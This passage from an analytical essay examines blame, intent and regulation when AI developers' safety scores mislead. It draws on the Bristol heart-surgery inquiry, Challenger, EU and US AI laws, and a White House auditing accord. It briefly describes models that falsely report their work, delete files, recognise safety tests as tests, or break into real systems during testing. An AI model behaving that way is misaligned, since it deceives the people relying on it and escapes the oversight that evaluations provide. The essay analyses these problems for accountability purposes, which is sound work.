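The BRI Inquiry (2001) is a good test of the argument because it found both good motives and grave harm. It examined children's heart surgery between 1984 and 1995 at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, which Bevan and Hood classify as an honest trier. In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, the death rate there after open-heart surgery on children under one was roughly double the rate elsewhere in England. Between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more of these children died than expected at a typical unit. The difficulty of the cases did not account for the difference, although some of the doctors thought they had been treating harder ones.

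The inquiry called the staff "dedicated and well-motivated". Yet people had first raised concerns about the service in 1986–87, and from 1988 some did so inside the hospital. In 1990 an anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, wrote to the chief executive, then collected data and showed them to more and more colleagues. By 1990 at the latest, the clinicians had figures showing how badly their results compared with other centres'. They were reassured by their 1990 results, which were an exception, and carried on. The hospital did not formally stop the surgery until 1995.

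Bristol therefore counts against the idea that blame requires a bad intention. The inquiry found that nobody had wilfully harmed patients, but that some people "could and should" have behaved differently. It criticised some for their approach to management, others for a lack of leadership and insight, and others for failing to treat parents with respect and candour. In 1998 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had already found the chief executive and two surgeons guilty of serious professional misconduct. It struck off the chief executive and one surgeon, and barred the other surgeon from operating on children for three years. The inquiry deliberately disregarded these verdicts and left questions of negligence to the courts. Its finding that nobody wilfully harmed patients is compatible with the Council's verdicts, because a person can mean well and still fall far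 short of a professional standard.

#### Hindsight and openness

Defenders of good-faith teams can reply that a gap often looks obvious only afterwards. The BRI Inquiry noted that investigators pick a few documents out of a "snowstorm" of paper, and so give those documents an importance that busy staff may not have seen at the time. It accepted that its own verdict on the quality of care was largely "the judgment of hindsight", since the clinicians would have needed a different mindset to reach it. It did not extend this to its conclusion that teamwork had been poor, because people in the field already knew how much teamwork mattered in this kind of surgery.

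That exception suggests it is fair to judge developers by what careful people in the field already knew. If nobody had yet thought of testing long unsupervised jobs, C did nothing wrong by leaving them out.

Another reply is that a developer that expects condemnation for every honest error has a reason to look for fewer errors and to publish less about those it finds. The BRI Inquiry called the culture of blame "a major barrier" to openness and recommended abolishing lawsuits for clinical negligence. Under its proposals, staff who reported a serious event within 48 hours would be immune from disciplinary action, but staff who failed to report one could face it. The proposals would thus shift blame from making a mistake to failing to report it. Applied to B, the same rule would protect a team from blame only if it promptly published the tester's findings.

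This is a good reason to go easy on honest errors, but it doesn't settle whether the people who made them were at fault. Someone can deserve blame that it would be unwise to express. The inquiry also made its recommendations without testing whether immunity makes staff more open.

### Whose intent counts in a company

Saying that A intended something or that B believed something is a simplification, because people in a company know different things. One engineer may know that the published run was the best of 40, while a colleague in marketing knows that customers will take it as typical. If they never talk, nobody at the company knows that the figure will mislead.

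The car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy about safety, but no individual was legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) describes this case and calls such a shortfall a "responsibility gap".

Drawing on work with Philip Pettit, List argues that an organised group can be responsible over and above its members. To be responsible, the group must be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgement, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and control its choices. List's case that groups can be agents starts from the fact that social scientists often explain what companies do by treating them as having beliefs and goals. If researchers need such explanations, that is some reason to think that companies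 really are agents.

A voting puzzle that List takes from research on courts helps explain this. In a version set at an AI developer, three managers must decide whether a test score supports the claim that a model is safe. They agree that it does only if the test is sound, the published run is typical and the test covers the ways customers use the model.

| | Test sound? | Run typical? | Uses covered? | Claim supported? |
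|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three managers think the score does not support the claim. But suppose the company's procedure is to have them vote on the three questions separately and derive the answer from the results. Each question gets two votes out of three, so the company publishes a claim that none of the managers believes. One could still blame the managers for letting it go out, or blame whoever designed the procedure.

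Peter French, whose work List cites as the classic treatment of corporate responsibility, located a company's intentions in its internal decision structure, meaning its chain of command and the rules that make a decision the company's own. On this view, A intended to mislead if its executives chose to withhold the bad runs through A's normal procedures. One objection is that official rules usually forbid wrongdoing. If A's rules required staff to publish every run, whoever withheld the bad ones broke the rules, and the deception would seem not to be A's act. A defender could look instead at how A makes decisions in practice, but then the official structure would no longer determine which acts belong to the company.

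The philosopher Anthony Quinton rejected this approach. He called talk of a group's beliefs and attitudes "plainly metaphorical" and held that it refers indirectly to the group's members. List answers that this may be true of a loose group such as the industrial working class, but not of a company with procedures for making decisions. The example of the three managers supports List's answer, because "the company claims that the model is safe" cannot be shorthand for what they think. But while the example shows how a procedure can produce a mistaken claim that nobody believes, it is much harder to imagine a procedure that produces a plan to deceive when nobody has such a plan.

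Critics also object that blaming groups violates principles of fairness and individual responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*. A fine on A, for example, would also fall on shareholders who knew nothing. List concedes that wanting someone to hold responsible does not prove that anyone is responsible. If pedestrians are hurt in a freak stampede, there may be no individual or collective culprit.

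The dispute matters less than it seems for most purposes. Even without deciding whether B has intentions of its own, we can fault it for having no procedure that would catch neglected risks. The dispute matters most when someone wants to accuse a company of deceit but cannot find a person who meant to deceive.

### Organisational wrongs without bad motives

A common explanation of corporate misconduct is that managers weigh what they would gain by breaking a rule against the likely penalty. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, argues that researchers have often assumed this "amoral calculator" model and seldom tested it. One review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies found evidence of careful weighing in only two. Some managers do fit the model, such as the executives who fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment and admitted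 they had known it was illegal. But researchers can rarely observe these decisions being made, so nobody knows how common calculated misconduct is.

Vaughan, a sociologist, is best known for studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The official report described production pressures, rule violations and a cover-up, which made the managers seem calculating. Vaughan concluded that the accident had "resulted from mistake, not misconduct". After earlier flights, engineers had found unexpected damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. Over time, damage that the design did not allow for came to seem normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

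An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose its rule is to delay a release if the model recognises more than 2% of its safety tests as tests. One model recognises 3%, and after a careful study the staff decide this is harmless. The next recognises 5%, which does not look much worse than 3%. A few releases later the figure is 15%, and new staff have never seen the limit enforced. The safety scores now mean less, although no one decided to mislead anybody.

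Whether this excuses the staff depends partly on how we read an ambiguous standard for negligence. The *Model Penal Code* compares a negligent person with a reasonable person "in the actor's situation". If the situation includes a workplace where everyone accepts 15%, the staff behaved much as anyone there would have. If it includes only the rule and the test results, a reasonable person would have delayed the release. The broader reading is more lenient toward individuals, but it would let a company excuse its staff by lowering its standards for all of them.

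The excuse gets weaker when an organisation repeats its mistake. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan published her book on the Challenger disaster, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven. The investigating board, on which Vaughan served, reached findings similar to those on Challenger. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, a woman at a NASA lunch burst into tears and told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again."

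#### Institutional corruption

Political theorists describe another kind of wrong that needs no bad motive. Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, discusses five US senators who accepted campaign money from Charles Keating, the head of a savings and loan business, and improperly pressured regulators to help him. Raising money and helping constituents are legitimate parts of a senator's job, and at least some of the five did not seem to have the motives of typical corrupt politicians. Their conduct could still damage the democratic process as much as bribery.

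Thompson's *Two Concepts of Corruption* defines institutional corruption by three features: an institution or its officials receive a benefit that helps them do their proper work, they systematically provide a service to the benefactor, and the conditions tend to undermine the procedures that support the institution's main purposes. A nonprofit that tests AI models could fit this description, because it needs early access to models, which only developers can give. If its staff gradually stop proposing tests that annoy developers, the results become worse evidence, even though the access remains useful and nobody has taken a bribe. The concept suits such relationships better than B, which had no benefactor.

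Theorists disagree about whether institutional corruption requires anyone to be at fault. Thompson holds that individuals can be responsible for trying to end it even when none of them had a corrupt motive. Seumas Miller says that it typically requires someone who intended or foresaw the damage, or could have avoided contributing to it. When there is no such person, he prefers the term "corrosion", as when a court system declines over decades because its funding shrinks. Maria Paola Ferretti goes further than Miller and argues that one can always trace institutional corruption back to culpable individuals. Thompson and Miller disagree less than they seem to, since many well-meaning people could have avoided contributing to the damage. The staff of the testing nonprofit, for instance, could have kept proposing awkward tests.

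#### Responsibility for repair

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young separated responsibility from guilt. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and cannot afford another. Landlords and employers follow the law and nobody treats Sandy especially badly, but together their ordinary decisions put her at risk of homelessness. Young argued that everyone who helps to keep such a system going shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, even if nobody is guilty of past wrongdoing. This responsibility is greater for people who have more power over the system or more to gain from it.

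On this view, C can owe its customers something without having wronged them. Once it learns that its test leaves out long unsupervised jobs, it should help develop tests that cover them. So should the test's designers, rival developers and large customers who compare models by a single score. A wealthy developer that could pay for new tests would owe more than a small firm that uses the model to write invoices.

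If C knows about the gap and does nothing for three years, calling its responsibility purely forward-looking seems too generous. Martha Nussbaum raised this objection in a foreword to Young's book, arguing that people who keep failing to meet such a responsibility become guilty. That seems right, and it means that being blameless for how a gap arose excuses leaving it open only for a limited time.

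### Blame for what a developer claims

A developer that is not to blame for the gap between its score and its model's safety can still be to blame for what it says about the score. C could truthfully say that its model's rate of false reports in simulated office tasks fell from 20% to 5%. It would be at fault if it instead announced that the model is now honest about its work, because that is false.

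C does not know that the announcement is false, so it is at worst careless in saying something false. But stating something as a fact implies having grounds for it, and C knows that its grounds cover only office tasks and that it never checked long unsupervised jobs. C has therefore knowingly overclaimed, even though the test result came from honest work.

Disclosure can also remove much of the blame for a bad indicator. If A had published the 5% figure with a note that it was the best of 40 runs and that the average was 20%, the figure would have been nearly useless but would not have deceived anyone who read the note. B could have said that it had stopped working on file deletion. Customers would then have known what they were buying, though neither statement would have made a model safer, and B might still deserve criticism for its priorities.

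In a large company, the people who run a test often do not write the advertisement. A safety team may produce a careful report, which a marketing team then shortens to a slogan. Marketing staff who never ask what the test covered are careless. If the safety team sees the slogan before the launch and does not object, its members may be more to blame than the marketers because they know more.

Parents at Bristol relied on an implied claim of this sort. The government had designated the hospital as a specialist centre for heart surgery on babies, so parents assumed that the care would be good. Few knew that there were no agreed standards for it. The BRI Inquiry found that what doctors told parents was often partial, confusing and unclear. Some parents believed that surgeons had misled them, while others praised the staff. The prevailing view then was that parents needed protection from too much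 information, so Bristol's way of obtaining consent would not have stood out elsewhere as poor practice. An AI developer has a much weaker excuse for leaving out the limits of a test, since it can usually state them in a sentence.

### People who set bad targets

The people who choose a measure can be at fault too. At Bristol, "performance" sometimes meant the number of cases treated, and the BRI Inquiry notes that funding depended on treating a target number. In the 1980s the government introduced performance indicators that let health authorities compare their finances and staffing, but not the quality of their care. A hospital could do well on such measures even if too many of its patients died.

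The BRI Inquiry concluded that no one outside the hospital was monitoring quality either. The advisory group that oversaw specialist centres thought that the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons did this, while the college thought that the advisory group or the hospital trust did.

List says that regulators and policy makers may share responsibility for what an organisation does if they played their part knowingly and voluntarily. The same degrees of fault apply to them as to developers. An official who approves models on the strength of one test, while suspecting that it misses the most dangerous uses, is reckless. A test designer who clearly states that the test covers only office tasks has done much less wrong than a buyer who ignores the statement. Bevan and Hood point out that those who set targets have incentives to cheat, just as managers do. A minister who has promised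 shorter waiting times, for example, may not want to look closely at good figures.

A bad target is a better excuse for some developers than for others. B can fairly complain about the target if its customers asked only about false reports, although B knew more about its model than they did. A has no such complaint, because it would have deceived its customers whatever the test had measured. Blaming the people who set a target does not reduce the blame that others deserve. The Department of Health accepted ultimate responsibility for failings in the systems around Bristol, but the inquiry still criticised five people who had worked at the hospital trust and three who had not.

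## What intent changes about the regulatory response

A regulator often has to act on a misleading safety score long before anyone can establish who was at fault. How quickly it can act depends partly on what it must prove. A legislature can limit punishment for false statements to developers who knew the statements were false, extend it to careless developers, or apply it regardless of the developer's state of mind.

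To compare these options, suppose that developers A, B and C each publish their 5% figure and say that their model is therefore safe for any kind of work. The claim is false in all three cases, but only A knows it, though C's staff know that they tested only office tasks.

### Fault standards in AI laws

Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, only if they broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". Punishable acts include giving the Commission "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

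The maximum fine is the same for both states of mind. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets the amount. Intent is not on that list, though a deliberate breach could count as a graver one.

If the Commission requested safety results and received the claim about any kind of work, it could fine A for an intentional breach. It could fine B for a negligent breach if a careful developer would have kept checking file deletion. C would also risk a fine, because it made a sweeping claim after testing one kind of work. If C had sent only the office-task figure and explained what the test covered, the Commission would have had little basis for a fine.

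The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office among the changes. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the office now has sole oversight of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The fault standard in Article 101 seems unchanged, since the Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 marks no amendment to that article.

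The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans developers of the most powerful models from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bill also bars developers with annual revenue above $500 million from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

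A statement escapes the ban only if it meets both conditions, so an honest belief is not enough. Misreporting in office tasks would rarely amount to a catastrophic risk. But if the three developers had made the same claims about a test of whether a model evades human control, A would fail the first condition. B would meet the first but could fail the second, and C's sweeping claim could also fail the second.

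New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the Act in 2026, contains the same bans and exception. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) describe the amended text as final in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York reached this standard by broadening its law, and California by narrowing its bill. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of New York's law prohibited only "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in connection with documents produced under the Act. The amendment therefore made careless statements punishable too. In California, an analysis for the State Assembly lists the good-faith exception among the changes that narrowed the bill. California also cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE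 Act* reports that New York made the same cut for first violations and lowered its maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million.

The exception covers statements but not conduct, so a large developer that breaks its own safety framework through an honest mistake can still face a penalty in either state. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Both laws require a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but a company whose framework was vague from the start may never have to change it.

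### Consumer protection and securities fraud

Older American laws also apply to AI developers, and they differ sharply on whether they require intent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and C had none for its claim about long unsupervised jobs.

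Securities fraud usually requires much more. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that investors who sue under the main anti-fraud rule must prove an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Lower courts also accept recklessness. Since a 2007 ruling, investors' complaints have had to state facts that make fraudulent intent at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. A repeated test that gives 20% instead of A's 5% might not be enough if A could plausibly blame different settings. The log of withheld runs would probably be enough, but investors seldom have such records when they file.

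The table applies each rule to the claim that the model is safe for any kind of work.

| Rule | State of mind required | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the claim answers a Commission request | Intent or negligence | Liable | Liable if careless | Liable if careless |
| California and New York, if the claim concerns catastrophic risk | None, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Liable | Liable if its belief was unreasonable | Liable if its belief was unreasonable |
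| FTC rule on deception | None | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Securities fraud, if the claim misled investors | Intent or recklessness | Liable | Not liable unless it ignored a warning | Probably not liable |

The difference is partly due to the penalties a losing company faces. A first FTC case over a deceptive claim often ends in an order to stop, and the agency can usually seek fines only if the company has broken an earlier order or knowingly broken an established rule. A securities suit after a fall in share price can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, so courts and Congress have made such suits harder to bring. The government can still bring some securities cases for negligence. The EU's rule is harsher than either American model in one respect, because it combines a low standard of fault with potentially enormous fines.

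### The regulator's two mistakes

A regulator that cannot see a developer's motive can mistake a structural failure for fraud, or the reverse. Developers can learn from either mistake to keep quiet.

Suppose a developer discovers that its published score is misleading. Correcting the problem would cost *k*, the penalty for fraud is *F*, and if the developer says nothing, the regulator will discover the problem with probability *p*. If the regulator treats every misleading score as fraud, then

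cost of disclosure = *F* + *k*, and expected cost of silence = *p*(*F* + *k*)

Silence is cheaper whenever discovery is uncertain. If the regulator instead treats every misleading score as an honest mistake and only demands a correction, disclosure costs *k* and silence costs *pk* on average, so silence is cheaper again. Disclosure becomes cheaper only if the regulator spares developers that come forward and punishes those that knew and said nothing. It then costs *k*, against *p*(*F* + *k*) for silence, and the penalty has to satisfy

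*F* > *k*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If a correction costs $2 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $8 million. California's maximum of $1 million would be far too small, although a developer may commit several violations at once and also risks bad publicity and lawsuits. The Bristol inquiry's proposal to protect hospital staff who reported a serious event within 48 hours followed similar logic.

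Punishing honest mistakes as fraud also encourages legalism, in which a company follows the wording of a rule and loses interest in its purpose. In *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of American inspectors, Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described how companies that felt unreasonably treated shared less information, contested more citations and did only what the rules required. An AI developer's lawyers might rewrite a frank account of a test's weaknesses until nothing in it could be false.

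Leniency towards fraud does more direct harm. If A's only punishment is having to publish the true figure, it keeps whatever it earned in the meantime. B loses customers to A because it reported accurately on its own test, and other developers may conclude that honest reporting would put them at a disadvantage.

### Beginning with persuasion

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way for regulators to act without first working out a company's motive. Their pyramid of responses starts with persuasion at the base and rises through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and licence suspension to licence revocation. A regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the company does not cooperate and comes back down if it does.

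Ayres and Braithwaite reasoned that most companies have mixed motives. Punishing them immediately can destroy their willingness to cooperate, but companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Severe sanctions help even when the regulator rarely uses them, because companies take persuasion more seriously when they know sanctions could follow.

The regulator must be able to check whether a problem exists and whether the company has fixed it. American regulators did roughly this with Volkswagen, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015. After independent tests found high emissions on the road, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and, in December 2014, recalled cars for a software update. Regulators tested the updated cars and found little improvement. They then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the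 results, and Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device. The second test and the credible threat to withhold approval together exposed the fraud. If regulators had accepted the recall as proof of cooperation, the deception might have lasted much longer.

Under this method, the regulator would first tell each of the three developers privately that the claim about any kind of work appears to be false. B and C would probably investigate and correct it. The regulator might never learn which of them had neglected other safety work, but it could ask for a correction without knowing that. A might publish another carefully chosen result, so the regulator would have to run the test itself.

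Starting with persuasion lets A profit from its deception until someone catches it, and then avoid punishment by cooperating at once. With a 20% chance of discovery each year, A can expect to profit for about five years before the first warning. Persuasion is also a poor first response to a danger that could kill many people before the regulator can try another. Clear evidence of deceit or extreme danger should therefore justify starting higher up the pyramid.

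Escalation also requires a more severe sanction to escalate to. California's attorney general can sue for penalties, but SB 53 does not provide for taking a model off the market. The three federal bills that would let a new regulator block dangerous models would add such a sanction to the top of the pyramid, as would the EU's power to restrict or recall a general-purpose model.

### Punishment, correction and a duty to test

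A legislature can punish false statements, order corrections regardless of motive, or require developers to find out whether their gains generalize, and each approach works best on a different kind of developer.

Punishing misstatements is the most obvious response to A. It affects B and C only if they overstate their results, and they can avoid punishment by writing that false reports fell to 5% "in simulated office tasks". That qualifier helps customers who read carefully, but it doesn't make either model safer.

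Developers may also respond by saying less. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* discuss whether the ban gives companies another reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. One thinks the penalty for bad-faith falsehoods is worthwhile if companies must give enough detail. SB 53 does require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the unredacted material for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions hid a lie.

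A duty to correct applies whatever the reason for the error. Under United States recall law, a car manufacturer has to remedy a dangerous defect even if it took every care. New York's amended law applies the idea to a minor matter, the filing in which large developers list their owners and contacts. The state may charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information in that filing, and the provision does not mention intent. A similar rule for safety scores would give B and C a reason to act quickly once someone found the problem.

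It would do nothing before then. C has no reason to suspect it needs to correct anything, and A would lose very little by waiting for someone to catch it. Incident reporting helps only slightly. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and, from January, within 72 hours in New York, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, so developers could leave out thousands of deleted files or false reports.

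A duty to test whether gains are general would apply directly to C. Before calling its model honest, C would have to check the model's reports on new tasks and in the main settings where customers use it. B might have to re-examine file deletion before claiming its model was safe overall. But A could choose among the new results as easily as it chose among the old ones, so the duty would have to come with access for outside testers or penalties for lying about the results.

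Existing laws stop well short of such a duty. California requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* notes that the final law omitted the third-party audits that earlier proposals would have required. EU law is more demanding because the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and fine a provider that intentionally or negligently denies it access.

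A broad duty to test could also be wasteful. Nobody can test every use of a general-purpose model, and a small developer might spend its whole safety budget proving that a modest improvement holds in settings where failure would be harmless. The duty is easiest to justify when it grows with the breadth of the claim and the harm that failure could cause. A developer that claimed an improvement only in office tasks would then have less to test than one that called its model safe.

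### Should liability depend on intent?

One argument for making liability independent of intent is that intent is hard to prove. The evidence usually sits in a company's own emails and logs, and a developer that expects a lawsuit can keep awkward conversations out of writing. Another is that customers whose files disappear suffer the same loss whether the developer lied, was careless or had bad luck. A rule that punishes developers only for problems they knew about also gives them a reason not to look for problems.

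Suppose C could test long unsupervised jobs for $1 million, with a 10% chance of finding and fixing a defect that would otherwise cost customers $30 million. The test would save customers $3 million on average. If C is liable only for deliberate deception, testing benefits only its reputation. If C must pay for the harm regardless of fault, spending $1 million on the test saves it $3 million in expected payments.

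A negligence rule could produce the same result. Under the American judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, people are negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. But a court would have to estimate the 10% chance years later, when the flaw is already known. Liability without fault leaves that estimate to the developer, which is usually better placed to make it, but it works only if customers can trace their losses to the model and the developer can afford to pay.

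On the other hand, it seems unfair to treat C like A. If the law calls both deceptive, customers lose a useful warning about which developer to avoid. Developers may also publish fewer results, or stop measuring things that could later be used against them. A clumsy rule could discourage candour such as Anthropic's report that its training on test-like scenarios barely improved behaviour elsewhere.

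These objections are strong against punishment without fault but weaker against correction and compensation. Telling C to withdraw a false claim is not an insult, and someone has to bear the cost of the deleted files. A sensible rule could require correction in every case and make careless developers pay for the harm they cause, while reserving heavy penalties for developers that knew or strongly suspected that their claims were false. Intent would affect the size of the penalty without delaying the correction. The FTC's powers already work somewhat like this, since the agency can stop a deceptive claim without proving intent but usually has to show more before it can seek a fine.

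### Audits under the White House accord

As of December 2026, the main federal effort in the United States is voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord as leaving room for later federal legislation. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said companies would review risks internally, bring in outside auditors and have their boards independently review the auditors' reports.

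The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the White House's AI task force on December 3. Stan (2026) reports the new timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

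The controls seem to have a fairly specific purpose. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That purpose matters because several companies' models broke into real systems during tests over the past year, but it leaves out most of what a safety indicator might misrepresent.

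If A, B and C had signed the accord, each part of it could help in different circumstances.

| Commitment | A's withheld runs | B's neglected work | C's untested jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | May know about them but answer to the people hiding them | Could notice, if it looks beyond the score | Could notice, if someone thinks to test them |
| Outside auditor | Could find them in a complete log of runs | Could notice, if the contract covers file deletion | Could notice, if free to devise new tests |
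| Minimum control standards | Unlikely to help | Might cover file deletion as unexpected access | Unlikely to help |
| Board committee | Depends on what the auditor reports | Depends on what the auditor reports | Depends on what the auditor reports |

Much therefore depends on the auditors, but the accord leaves their role largely undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai also warns that if an audit leaves out major risks, customers may take a narrow finding for a general endorsement. This would repeat C's problem at the level of the audit, because customers would treat an accurate audit of office tasks as evidence that the whole model is safe. Desai runs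 a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does have these gaps.

*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor with a similar interest, raises a similar worry that firms that do the work properly will be undercut by firms that don't. This could happen even if every auditor is honest. If developers choose their own auditors and prefer quick, agreeable ones, those firms will grow, much as careless laboratories did in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

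Evidence from industrial pollution suggests that the way companies hire auditors affects how truthfully the auditors report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the result cannot be credited to central payment alone. Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories normally did.

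The government's leverage is also uncertain. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the accord remains voluntary, so missing a deadline breaks a company's promise but is not necessarily illegal.

A company's public claims about its compliance are a separate matter. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC chairman helps lead the task force. The FTC has long treated broken public promises, such as those in privacy policies, as possible deception. If A advertised an independent audit that never took place, the agency could act without proving what A's managers intended. It would have a much weaker case against C for publishing a careful audit of office tasks and stating plainly that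 nobody had examined anything else.

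## Designing indicators for each kind of failure

An auditor who checked developer A's full log of test runs would discover A's deception, but the same check would reveal nothing wrong at B or C, whose figures are accurate. The designer of an indicator therefore has to decide which kinds of failure to guard against. The table shows how seven remedies affect five causes of failure. A dash means the remedy has little or no effect.

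| Remedy | Manipulation | Selection on noise | Neglect of unmeasured work | Surrogation | Narrow improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the data | Helps | Helps if auditors count every attempt | – | – | – |
| Keep tests secret or change them | Helps, except against false data | – | – | – | Helps |
| Hold a test out of training | Helps if outsiders run it | Helps if used once | – | – | Helps |
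| Repeat the test on fresh tasks | – | Helps | – | – | – |
| Add indicators | Helps if one trick cannot raise them all | Helps if their errors are independent | Helps if they cover that work | Helps | Helps if they cover new situations |
| Soften the incentive | Helps | – | Helps | May help | – |
| Let staff choose and question measures | – | – | May help | Helps | – |

### Auditing the data

Auditing the data means checking published figures against the records behind them. Bevan and Hood call the lack of such checks in the English health service an "audit hole". Much of the data came from the organisations the government was rating, and a suspicious observer could conclude that ministers preferred not to look closely at good news. In the Soviet Union, the bodies that supervised factories wanted impressive figures as much as the factories did, and they knowingly overlooked gaming.

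Bevan and Hood want a separate organisation to take charge of performance data. They also recommend random visits and more face-to-face scrutiny, because a hospital is too complex to judge from figures alone. They expect these measures to reduce gaming but not end it. The Gujarat experiment, in which researchers assigned and paid the pollution auditors, is good evidence that independence makes reporting more truthful.

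The figures that AI developers report need similar checks. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, warns that independent tests do not always confirm them. Differences in test settings could explain some of the discrepancies.

An audit also helps with luck if the auditor counts every attempt, because readers can discount a score once they know it was the best of 20. It doesn't help with the other three causes. Certifying that B's 5% figure is accurate might even do harm if customers took that to mean the model was safe.

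### Secret and changing tests

Developers cannot train for particular questions they have never seen. Bevan and Hood suggest that targets should be "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are working or what speed triggers them.

A regulator could publish a list of 50 kinds of task and draw ten at random after a developer submits its model. Suppose the model fails 20% of the time, and preparing it for one kind of task cuts failures there to 1%. A developer with time to prepare for ten kinds could get a test failure rate of 1% if it knew which ten were coming. Under a random draw, the model would on average be ready for two of the ten and fail 16.2% of the time, as in the earlier ten-situation example, which is also its real average across all 50 kinds. The developer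 could still train narrowly, but doing so would no longer make the model look safer than it is.

Manheim discusses similar methods, including random weights and choosing the measures after the work is finished. These can seem unfair, and an evaluator with that much discretion might favour a friend, so Manheim suggests publishing the procedure in advance and having an uninvolved third party make the decision. People also work out secret measures as they see results. And secrecy doesn't prevent false data, since a developer that runs the test itself can report whatever it likes.

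#### The cost to comparability

If a test changes completely every year, nobody can tell whether a better score means better performance or easier questions. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, explains that designers of school tests therefore reuse some questions, often 20% or more of the previous year's, or try questions out on pupils beforehand. They want the repeated questions to be a small version of the whole test, which makes those questions as useful for coaching pupils as for comparing years.

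Neal's example is the regulation section of the US accountancy exam. The pass rate rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while the section's content and format stayed roughly constant. In 2011 the format changed but the content stayed much the same, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. Neal attributes this pattern to coaching companies, which had learned to prepare candidates for the old format. The new format may also have confused candidates who knew the material, so the fall does not precisely measure how much of the earlier rise came from coaching.

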